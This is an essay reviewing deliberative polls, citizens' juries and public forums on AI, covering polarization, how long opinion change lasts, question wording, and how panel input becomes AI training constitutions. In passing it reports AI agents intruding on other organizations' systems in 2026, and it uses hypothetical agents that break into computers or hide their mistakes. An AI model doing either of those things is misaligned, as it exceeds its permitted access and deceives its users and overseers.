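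In the metaverse forum, by contrast, variance rose among participants on 28 of the 71 questions (39%). Among the controls, it rose on only two, by less than 1% on each. Deliberation can therefore widen the spread of opinion on questions where repeating the survey would have narrowed it slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the issue, the arguments people raise and the opinions they start with. Many participants may have had no firm view of virtual worlds and picked a number near the middle, then moved up or down once they understood what a proposal involved. In that case, a wider spread would be a sign that they had formed opinions. The figures exclude people who answered "no opinion" in either survey. About 7% of answers in the first metaverse survey were "no opinion".

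Opinion mixing increased in both forums. In the chatbot forum, the controls' τ of 0.385 means that about 31 of every 100 pairs of controls reversed order between the two surveys. Among participants, about 34 of every 100 pairs did. Deliberation therefore added about three reversals per 100 pairs, and most of the reshuffling also occurred among people who only answered the survey twice.

The effect is small but consistent. Participants had a lower τ than controls on 41 of the 44 chatbot questions and 69 of the 71 metaverse questions. The same people answered all the questions in each forum, so these counts are weaker evidence than they would be if each question were an independent test. But the pattern appeared in two forums on different subjects, so it is probably not due to chance.

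Goyal and colleagues think the reshuffling suggests that people reconsidered their positions. But careless answers would also lower τ, and participants may have been tired by the second survey. Convergence alone can lower τ too. If two people's views move from 3 and 7 to 4.5 and 5.5, a random change of one point in each answer can then reverse their order. Convergence can't be the whole explanation, because τ was also lower in the metaverse forum, where opinions often spread out.

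People who started with extreme answers moved toward the average slightly more if they took part in the deliberation. Goyal and colleagues measured this by correlating people's first answers with their later changes, then reversing the sign. Random answers would score about 0.71, so a high score is weak evidence of this movement without a control group. The median difference between participants and controls was 0.048 for chatbots and 0.019 for the metaverse.

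The analysis leaves out demographic and identity questions, so it doesn't show whether the gap between supporters of different parties grew or shrank. That gap could grow even if a forum reduced the overall spread of opinion on chatbots.

### Which statements go with a change of opinion

Goyal and colleagues also studied what people said to one another. They couldn't match the transcripts of the Meta forums to individual survey questions, so they used a 2021 deliberative poll called *Shaping Our Future*, in which 617 people at American colleges and universities discussed electoral, climate and economic reforms. Language models rated 6,232 statements on three scales:

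- support for the proposal, from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive)
- justification, from 1 to 5, meaning how far the speaker backed up the point with examples or anecdotes
- novelty, from 1 to 5, meaning how far the statement introduced new ideas

The researchers compared the average ratings in each group with how much the group's average opinion changed on a scale from 0 to 10, adjusting for its starting opinion, the proposal and the number of statements. If statements averaged 1.5 for support in one group and a neutral 1 in another, the model predicts that opinion would rise by 0.8 points more in the first group. With one extra point of justification, the predicted difference grows to about 1.0. Novelty made no detectable difference.

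The justification score covers only examples and anecdotes, so a moving story could score higher than a careful argument without an example. The results therefore don't establish that good reasons persuade people and that new ones don't matter. The ratings of support are also somewhat uncertain. When four graduate students rated 40 of the statements, all four agreed on only 15, although the language model's ratings were at least as close to the other raters' average as individual students' ratings were.

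The bigger problem is that changes of opinion may have led to the statements, rather than the reverse. Someone who changed their mind while reading the briefing would probably speak in favor of the proposal later. To deal with this, Goyal and colleagues looked at people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of each group. These people's opinions also moved with the group's statements, by about 0.6 points for the same half-point difference in support. This makes it more likely that listening changed people's minds. However, people often stay quiet when others are already making their point, so the silent members of a supportive group might have become more supportive anyway. The poll also had no control group, and nobody assigned groups to hear particular kinds of statements.

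If the statements do persuade people, the same process could explain both convergence and polarization. The model predicts that two groups starting with the same opinion would end up 1.6 points apart if one group's statements averaged 1.5 for support and the other's averaged 0.5. Supportive and opposing statements partly cancel out in a mixed group, but they presumably didn't in Boulder and Colorado Springs.

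### When the same facts divide people

People can also polarize without talking to anyone. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 1,862 Americans online about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. About 1,500 people read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in nanoparticles. Everyone then rated the benefits against the risks on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

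The researchers had also asked about people's values. Hierarchical individualists are comfortable with differences in rank and want people and markets left alone. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and put more weight on the common good. Braman and colleagues expected hierarchical individualists to dismiss claims about technological risk, because such claims can justify restrictions on business, and egalitarian communitarians to accept them for much the same reason.

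| Group | Definition only | With benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The overall average was almost identical with and without the information. But egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 points more favorable than hierarchical individualists without it and 0.24 points less favorable with it. A balanced briefing on AI could likewise widen the gap between two groups without changing the average.

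The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The swing of 0.32 points is only about a tenth of the scale's range. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1 point (assumed here for illustration) and the four combinations of values were equally common, the 95% margin of error would be about as large as the swing. The researchers also used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance in the direction they expected. The gap that opened between Republicans and Democrats wasn't statistically significant.

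A more recent experiment suggests that information about AI could bring opinions closer together. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People who started out positive about the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and people who started out negative reacted more to the optimistic one. In the nanotechnology study, by contrast, people used the information to confirm the outlook they already had.

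The two experiments may differ because Battiston and colleagues attributed their statements to a fictitious politician. Readers might have rejected the same arguments if they had come from a party leader they disliked. In late 2024, AI also wasn't a major party issue in any of the three countries.

#### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Polls from 2026 show larger gaps on other questions. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two questions differ too much to show that the gap between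 the parties grew from one point to 24 in 15 months, because someone can be more concerned than excited about AI without thinking its risks are very serious.

Pew Research Center has asked some of the same questions repeatedly, which allows a better comparison. The table shows the share of each party's supporters with little or no confidence in each institution.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 → 2026 | Democrats, 2024 → 2026 |
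|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% → 61% | 54% → 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% → 53% | 59% → 65% |

The reversal on government is probably due largely to the change of president in January 2025, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party. The new 12-point gap on companies is harder to explain that way, and suggests that views of the AI industry itself are starting to divide along party lines.

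Americans still largely agree on what should be done. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. If each party's supporters make up about half the population, at least 60% of each party must agree, even if everyone in the other does. Opinion on AI therefore seems partly partisan, with a wide gap on how serious the risks are and a much narrower one on some remedies.

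A workshop group can therefore vary in age, gender and education and still be politically like-minded. Organizers could also balance groups by party and report the gap between the parties' views before and after the workshop. They could also check whether either side sees the experts as political opponents, because a briefing that was balanced in 2023 may not look balanced to both parties now.

### Experts who didn't converge

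Discussion can also leave people about as far apart as they were. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger of AI. The 11 concerned participants were all experts on the subject. The 11 skeptics were two subject experts and nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The project is one of the most thorough attempts to resolve a disagreement about AI risk through discussion, though it was neither a deliberative poll nor a futures workshop.

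Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, exchanged written arguments and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main forecast was the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
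|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the concerned group's median forecast and the skeptics' shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 167. Nearly all the change came from the concerned group, and the discussion may not have caused much of it. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The study had no control group of similar experts, so it is unclear how much forecasts would have fallen without the discussion.

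The two camps failed to converge, but they did not polarize either, since the gap between them shrank a little rather than growing. The distinction matters to organizers, who should change how they run discussions that polarize people or stop holding them. A discussion that leaves people's views where they were may still help them understand the disagreement.

Both groups of forecasters could summarize the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act on their own. Answering that question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

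Much of the disagreement came from broader views of how the world works. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. Eight weeks of work by specialists didn't resolve these differences, so an afternoon's discussion among members of the public is unlikely to. But they might change their minds more than the specialists did, because they usually have less settled views and less of a reputation to defend.

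The gap between the groups was much smaller for severe harm over the next thousand years, which included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. People who disagree about likelihood can also agree about what to do. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, because both were far too high.

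## Whether the changed judgments last

Most of the surveys described so far took place on the last day of an event or minutes after an experiment, while the arguments were fresh. A company or legislature that acts on the results will usually do so months later, so it needs to know whether participants would still give the same answers and, if not, why.

### Four tests of a stable preference

Suppose participants in a deliberative poll want the law to require an outside test before a company releases an AI agent. Researchers can check how stable this preference is in four ways:

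- ask the same people the same question months later
- reword the question or offer different alternatives
- take a second group from the same population through the same process
- give the same people relevant new facts and ask again

A stable preference should stay the same after a delay, under a new wording and in a new group, but it can change in response to new facts. If no new facts would change someone's answer, it may never have depended on the facts. For example, someone may support the test because they believe that agents often break into other organizations' computers. If they then learn that a new safeguard stops nearly all break-ins, they have a good reason to change their mind.

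People can also change their answers too easily, for instance after every headline. Researchers should therefore check that relevant facts change people's answers in a sensible direction and that irrelevant facts don't change them.

### The same people months later

America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, had one of the longest follow-ups. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed 523 registered voters before and after a weekend of discussion and again ten months later. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions. The researchers combined 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans and Democrats into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average scores, from *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects*, were:

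| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

After ten months, a little over a quarter of the shift on immigration remained, and about a sixth of the shift on foreign policy. Only the small change on health care lasted almost in full. Even the shifts that remained may not be due to the weekend, because the long-term effect on policy views appeared to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with controls. Drop-out is unlikely to explain this, since 491 of the 523 participants answered the later survey.

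The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on political behavior. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points among the controls. Participants were also following the campaign more closely. Fishkin and colleagues think that deliberation made people more politically engaged, which affected their votes. Their analysis assumes that no unmeasured factor influenced both engagement and voting, which is hard to verify. An AI workshop could similarly leave people paying more attention to AI after their opinions had drifted back, so a follow-up should ask about both attention and opinions.

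Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll shows what the public thinks when it has just engaged with the competing arguments. They don't see the return to earlier opinions as a failure of public consultation, because people's memories naturally fade once they go back to their usual friends and media. This defense is reasonable for a one-time recommendation but less convincing for a rule that stays in force for years, because the participants themselves may stop supporting it.

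Some changes last. In a later America in One Room poll, on democratic reform, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30% to 48% and was still 38% three months afterwards. But the organizers' summary covers only proposals on which the change was still significant then, so it can't show how often changes fade.

#### A lasting change after a lopsided hearing

A citizens' jury in Dublin had a stronger long-term effect. One Sunday in November 2003, its members considered whether Ireland should burn household waste and whether to build an incinerator in the city's Ringsend area. Fifty-five members completed surveys that morning and again that evening. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that incinerators were essential to waste management fell from 4.3 to 1.9, and agreement with building one in Ringsend fell from 3.7 to 1.7.

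By June 2004, jurors had moved back by 0.85 points on the general question, about a third of the original shift, and by 0.56 points on Ringsend, about a quarter. (The researchers call the interval nine months, but November to June is seven.) The jurors were still about 1.7 points more opposed than other Dublin residents on both questions, although the two groups had held similar views before the jury. Only 41% of the wider survey panel responded in 2004, so the residents who answered may not have been typical.

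The hearing was far from balanced. Dublin City Council, which had proposed the incinerator, refused to take part, and its opponents made a much more effective case. The jury then voted unanimously against incineration. Jurors may have kept their new opinion because they never heard a strong case for the other side, or because they had publicly committed to a verdict. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* warns against presuming that a change of opinion is a good outcome of deliberation, and it would be equally wrong to presume this of a change that lasts.

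#### Stable averages and changing answers

In Denmark, individual opinions kept shifting after a deliberative poll on the euro, held shortly before the country's September 2000 referendum. Andersen and Hansen (2002), in *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen*, surveyed 364 participants when they were recruited and at the start and end of the weekend event. Three months later, 355 of them answered again.

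Average agreement that the euro would help Danish business was 72 out of 100 at recruitment, 74 at the end of the weekend and 69 three months later. Although the average changed little, half of the participants chose a different answer on the five-point scale three months after the weekend than at the end of it. Only 6% switched between agreeing and disagreeing.

Participants still remembered what they had learned. The share who knew that countries using the euro could face fines for excessive deficits rose from 41% at recruitment to 80% after the weekend and was 82% three months later. But the referendum had taken place in the meantime, and Andersen and Hansen suggest that some people may have adjusted their views to the result.

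Andersen and Hansen conclude that the poll didn't make opinions more stable, and they question whether it should have. People who keep weighing arguments may keep adjusting their answers. Involve describes a citizens' panel on health priorities in which more deliberation sometimes made people more open to changing their views. However, Andersen and Hansen interviewed their control group only once, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their answers anyway. In Meta's forums, many people in the control group changed places in the ranking of opinions without deliberating.

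Jensen, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening*, found signs that opinions grew more stable in a later Danish poll. People's answers correlated more strongly between later surveys than between the first two, which the researchers attribute to online information and deliberation. But panel conditioning could produce the same pattern, and only a comparison with controls who take every survey would rule it out.

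#### No long-term follow-up on AI

No one seems to have published a survey of participants taken months after a deliberation or futures workshop on AI. Yadav compares opinions in Saudi Arabia before and after a forum but describes no later survey, and neither does *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, the supplement to the Norwegian study. It is therefore unknown whether the Norwegian participants still supported using algorithms in parole decisions a year after the event.

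The organizers of an AI forum could practically survey participants again after it ends. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes a July 2024 deliberative poll in which more than 400 young Americans discussed social media regulation and other subjects. Researchers surveyed them twice more after the event.

### Different wordings and different groups

Opinions can also appear to change because the question has changed. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters that offered different pairs of policies for advanced AI. The institute, which produces research on advanced AI to inform policymakers, wrote the questions itself and named the report after the majority it found, so readers have reason to treat it as an interested party.

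| Choice | Preferred the first option | Preferred the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

In this survey, 63% of voters chose a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% did when the alternative was mandatory standards. A voter who likes mandatory standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would answer this way. Support for banning local data centers also depended on the alternative, with 57% choosing a ban over a data center with no AI rules and 38% choosing it over one with safeguards. The survey suggests that voters rank the options fairly consistently, even though support for each one varies. A workshop that asks only whether people support a ban would miss that ranking.

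Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, but some of the questions described different policies, so wording alone can't explain the 19-point range. The survey also asked people to agree or disagree with three statements about keeping AI under control, and between 82% and 86% agreed. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see, so these figures may overstate support. The exact percentages are also uncertain because the participants came from online panels that people choose to join.

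Organizers can test the effect of wording by randomly assigning each participant one of two versions of a question and asking that same version before and after the deliberation. Suppose support rises from 50% to 60% with one wording and from 65% to 75% with the other. The wording affects the level of support but not the ten-point rise, so an organizer could be fairly confident that the event had moved opinion while remaining unsure how many people really supported the policy.

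Repeating the process with another group tests whether a result depends on who attended. Positive views of AI rose in all ten of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's national samples, but by very different amounts. The direction of the change seems much more repeatable than its size. The Scottish wind-farm juries also differed widely, despite hearing nearly the same witnesses.

Small panels can disagree by chance. If 60% of the public would support a proposal after deliberating, about 11% of randomly selected 24-person juries would have a majority against it. This assumes that jurors decide independently, and the results will probably vary more if they don't. A second jury with different facilitators would be a useful check before anyone treats a close verdict as the public's considered view.

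### People often don't notice that they have changed

Evidence from two Finnish mini-publics suggests that participants often can't accurately report how much an event changed their minds, which makes follow-up surveys more necessary. One brought together 135 people in 2006 to discuss nuclear power, and the other 207 people in 2012 to discuss immigration. When asked afterwards whether their position had changed, 22% of respondents in the nuclear mini-public and 21% in the immigration one said it had.

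Researchers compared these self-reports with people's before-and-after answers to eight questions about nuclear power or 14 about immigration. People who had switched sides on more questions were only slightly more likely to say they had changed their position, with correlations of 0.19 for nuclear power and 0.24 for immigration. In the immigration mini-public, people who reported a change had switched sides on an average of 3.1 questions, compared with 1.9 for those who reported no change.

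People whose views had become more extreme were especially unlikely to say that their views had changed. The correlations were −0.32 for nuclear power and −0.20 for immigration. Perhaps someone who goes from mild to strong opposition feels that the discussion has confirmed their view. A workshop could therefore make people's views more extreme while most of them sincerely reported that it hadn't changed their minds.

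The study may exaggerate how unaware people are that their opinions have changed. Careless answers can look like changes of opinion, and someone who changes their answers to two detailed questions may rightly feel that their general position is the same. Both mini-publics were experiments with no influence on policy, and people might remember a change of opinion better if it had consequences.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for surveys before and after a workshop. In the Danish euro poll, 76% of participants agreed that their opinion had become more nuanced. They may have been right, but we can't tell from that figure which opinions changed or by how much. Organizers should first compare each person's answers from before and after the workshop, then ask those whose answers changed why.

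### Judgments about a technology that keeps changing

A changed opinion can last but become outdated as AI improves. The AI Policy Institute notes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even at the slower rate, the tasks would have become about 24 times longer between Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots and June 2026.

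Events have also given people reasons to reconsider. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group working on defense. Later in the year, AI agents belonging to several companies intruded on other organizations' systems. Someone who approved of AI agents in 2025 might reasonably want stricter rules now. A follow-up survey would record their preference as unstable, even though they had a good reason to change it.

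To interpret such changes, researchers need to distinguish learning from drift. Learning means revising an opinion in response to relevant information, while drift is any other change, such as one that occurs because people have forgotten the arguments. A control group surveyed on the same dates accounts for the effect of the news, but it can't show whether people have changed their minds about the technology they first judged or are now judging a more capable one.

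One solution is to ask about both. Imagine a deliberative poll in November 2025 on an AI agent that books travel and asks before making each payment. Participants and controls rate their support for requiring an outside test before a company releases this agent, from 0 to 10. Ten months later, both groups rate the same proposal for the original agent and for the most capable agents then on sale. The figures are invented:

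| Group | Before | After the event | Ten months later, original agent | Ten months later, newest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Controls | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

The difference-in-differences calculations are:

- immediately after the event: (6.0 − 4.0) − (4.0 − 4.0) = 2.0
- original agent, ten months later: (5.8 − 4.0) − (4.2 − 4.0) = 1.6
- newest agents, ten months later: (8.0 − 4.0) − (7.6 − 4.0) = 0.4

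Four-fifths of the event's effect on participants' views of the original agent has lasted. Both groups want stricter rules for the newest agents, as they might after learning about more capable systems. News reports may have taught the controls much of what participants learned from the briefing, so the remaining difference of 0.4 points doesn't mean that participants have forgotten the event. Researchers who asked only about the newest agents could wrongly conclude that most of the event's effect had faded.

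If participants' support for testing the original agent had instead fallen to 4.3, the remaining effect would be (4.3 − 4.0) − (4.2 − 4.0) = 0.1. That would suggest drift, because controls who lived through the same events had barely changed their views of that agent. Researchers would need a fairly large sample to be confident about small differences. With 250 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2 points in individual changes, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.35 points.

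The higher ratings for the newest agents could still reflect a general mood of alarm. To test whether people respond to facts, researchers could randomly assign members of both groups to read one of three short reports before the follow-up questions: one about a break-in by an AI agent, one about a safeguard that prevented a break-in, or one about unrelated technology news. If people do respond to facts, support for testing should be higher after the break-in report than after the unrelated news, and the safeguard report should make them less worried about break-ins. The safeguard report might not reduce support for testing, though, because someone could reasonably conclude that an outside test is the best way to check that the safeguard works.

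## From a panel's conclusions to a target for AI training

Even if a panel's views on AI hold up ten months later and under different wording, a developer that wants to act on them still has to turn them into an alignment target. This is the statement of values, rules or preferences that the developer trains an AI system to follow. Anthropic calls its target a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so a new sentence in it can change how a model behaves.

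Participants rarely write those sentences themselves. They supply statements and ratings, and other people select, combine and reword them.

### Facts, values, priorities and accepted risks

A futures workshop produces several kinds of statement, and a developer should treat them differently. The examples in the table are invented.

| Statement | Kind | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
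| An AI agent will probably shut down a hospital's computers within five years. | Factual estimate | Check it against incident records and forecasts |
| An agent should never hide its mistakes from its user. | Value | Write it into the rules |
| Preventing break-ins matters more than making agents faster. | Priority | Use it when two rules conflict |
| We would accept a 1% chance of a one-day shutdown in return for shorter waiting times. | Accepted risk | Set a limit for releasing the agent |

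A developer should check a group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe as it would any other evidence. A group can deliberate carefully and still be wrong, and its estimate depends on what it has just heard. The Harvard audience's average estimate rose after an advocate's talk, and a different speaker might have lowered it. A company that trained a model to repeat a panel's figure would be teaching it to present popular opinion as fact. The panel's reasons may still be valuable, since a nurse, for example, may know things about hospital computers that no forecaster has considered.

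A group's view of acceptable risk is a preference. A security researcher may know better than a nurse how likely a break-in is, but can't work out from that how much danger patients should accept for shorter waits. The answer depends on how much people want the benefit and dread the harm, and the people who will live with both are the best authority on that.

Confusing a panel's estimate of a risk with the level of risk it would accept can lead to a decision the panel wouldn't want. Suppose a panel thinks an agent has a 10% chance of causing a shutdown, would accept 1%, and therefore votes against releasing it. Independent testers then put the chance at 0.5%. If the testers are right, a developer that follows the vote will withhold an agent whose risk the panel would have accepted. Organizers can avoid this by asking the panel a conditional question, such as whether the developer should release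 the agent if testers put the chance at 0.5%.

Setting a limit on risk isn't fully separate from estimating the risk. People can base a limit on a factual mistake, such as the belief that wards can't work on paper, so they need accurate information before they set one. Their limits may also depend on who profits and who gets hurt, which a single percentage leaves out. And a developer could get a low estimate by choosing optimistic testers, so the estimate should come from someone with no stake in the release.

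### A ranking of risks for OpenAI

One early project collected mostly priorities. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an online exercise held in June 2023 with 1,000 Americans, who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants repeatedly saw two statements about how to make AI safe and chose the more important one. They could also add their own statements. OpenAI had promised to consider the results.

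Only 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool came from participants. The organizers, an American nonprofit, wrote the other 92 with possible tests of AI models in mind. But the five highest-ranked statements all came from participants.

Moderation may have mattered more. The organizers removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also statements they couldn't act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." The ranking therefore can't show how many people would have put stopping AI first. A government could act on that view, though a developer choosing which tests to run can't do much with it.

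The top statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. A vote for it doesn't show whether the voter cared more about understanding or overreliance. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended both tests for overreliance and clearer public information, which together address both concerns. Statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked higher on average than statements about particular harms. But participants didn't rate how likely any harm was, so a low rank could mean that they considered a harm unlikely, mild or less urgent.

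OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the ranking would inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them. Six participants also discussed their concerns with the company at a roundtable. In its published response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work already under way. It did not name any test or release criterion it had changed because of the ranking.

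### Writing a constitution for a chatbot

The same nonprofit also worked with Anthropic on a project that began with public statements and ended with a trained model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) documents each step in enough detail to show who decided what.

The sample was 1,002 American adults who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Trials without this filter had produced many junk answers. The filter probably also excluded people whose lives AI will affect but who don't follow news about it.

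Participants wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes of "agree", "disagree" or "pass", which didn't record how strongly they felt. Moderators then cut the pool to 275 statements, mostly for routine reasons such as duplication. But they also dropped the proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot in 2023 couldn't do that, although an AI agent with an email account could.

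#### Choosing the winners

To select statements, the researchers used software that sorts people into opinion groups according to their votes. It found two groups, and each statement's score was:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. If 85% of each of the two groups agreed with it, it scored 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and just missed. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. With three groups, 85% support in each would give only 0.61.

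Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues added the highest-scoring public statements to theirs until it also had 95. They matched the number because they wanted the documents to be comparable and the training to work without other changes. The participants had no part in setting this cut-off, and a shorter or longer list would have been equally faithful to their votes.

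*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is only partly true, because either group could block a statement. If 95% of the larger group (708 people) and 40% of the smaller one (386 people) had agreed with a statement, about 76% of participants would have supported it, but its score would have been only 0.38. However, a minority could not get its own concerns included. A rule that mattered a great deal to a small religious community would have failed if most people had passed on it.

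#### From statements to rules

Three researchers merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea didn't gain weight just because several people had typed it. They then reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

The change is bigger for prohibitions. Participants had proposed that AI should never control humans. In the constitution, this became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." An absolute ban was replaced by a way to rank two responses, even if both violate the ban.

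Participants also didn't decide what should happen when rules conflict. Under the constitution, the model should be as helpful and as harmless as possible, and Huang and colleagues left the trade-off to the model. Priorities from a workshop would have been useful here, but the voting didn't record any.

#### Training and testing

In constitutional training, an AI model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers like the preferred ones. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that Anthropic's choices determined the rest of the training, including the harmful prompts used to train both models.

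The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially on disability, which the public constitution mentioned and Anthropic's did not. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but judged Anthropic's model slightly more harmless. Its lead of 22 rating points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

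On American political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of people's opinions than the other model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to take sides. The public may have wanted that, since many of its principles call for impartiality, and a model can follow the rules people choose for it without sharing their opinions.

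Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that earlier work hadn't investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The raters were paid workers, so the people who wrote the statements never judged the resulting chatbot. Anthropic reported in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to its own models' constitution.

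### From dialogue to policy clauses

Members of the public had more say over the final text in a project that OpenAI funded. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each set of guidelines took about two weeks, cost about $10,000, and drew on input from more than 1,500 Americans.

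A first group of 200 to 300 people learned about the subject, answered open questions in writing and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read everything, so each person voted on a small fraction of the answers and software predicted the remaining votes. Konya and colleagues then looked for answers with wide support, which they measured by the lowest level of agreement in any demographic group:

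bridging agreement = the smallest of the groups' shares agreeing

If 90% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 60% of Republicans agree with an answer, its bridging agreement is 60%, the lowest of the three. The average would be higher but would hide the least satisfied group.

GPT-4 turned the most widely supported answers into draft clauses. One participant had written that if people clearly intend to use vaccine information to make a decision about their health, the AI should prioritize reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. GPT-4 produced a clause from this and similar answers telling the AI to provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. It left out the condition about the user's intent and the advice to consult a professional, and added the links and studies. GPT-4 rated the original answer's support for the clause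 at 0.8 out of 1.

The facilitators usually received 30 to 40 draft clauses and kept 7 to 15. Experts, whom they found through personal networks, suggested revisions. Doctors, for example, asked for a ranking of medical evidence, and the facilitators added one. Consulting experts at this stage is sensible, but the choice of experts could influence the policy as much as the choice of speakers influences a citizens' jury.

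A second group commented on the revised text, and about 1,000 people voted on the final version after reading arguments for and against it. Each policy had 75% to 81% support overall and at least 70% in every demographic group. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%.

The final vote is a safeguard, since the public could have rejected the work of GPT-4, the facilitators and the experts. But it doesn't show that people would have preferred this version to another. Support for a policy also rose whenever participants evaluated its clauses one by one before answering again, so the result depends partly on whether organizers ask before or after that evaluation. Konya and colleagues produced written guidelines but didn't train a model on them.

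### Comparing the public with OpenAI's rules

People can agree that a chatbot should be fair and still disagree about what a fair answer looks like. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) therefore asked about specific answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

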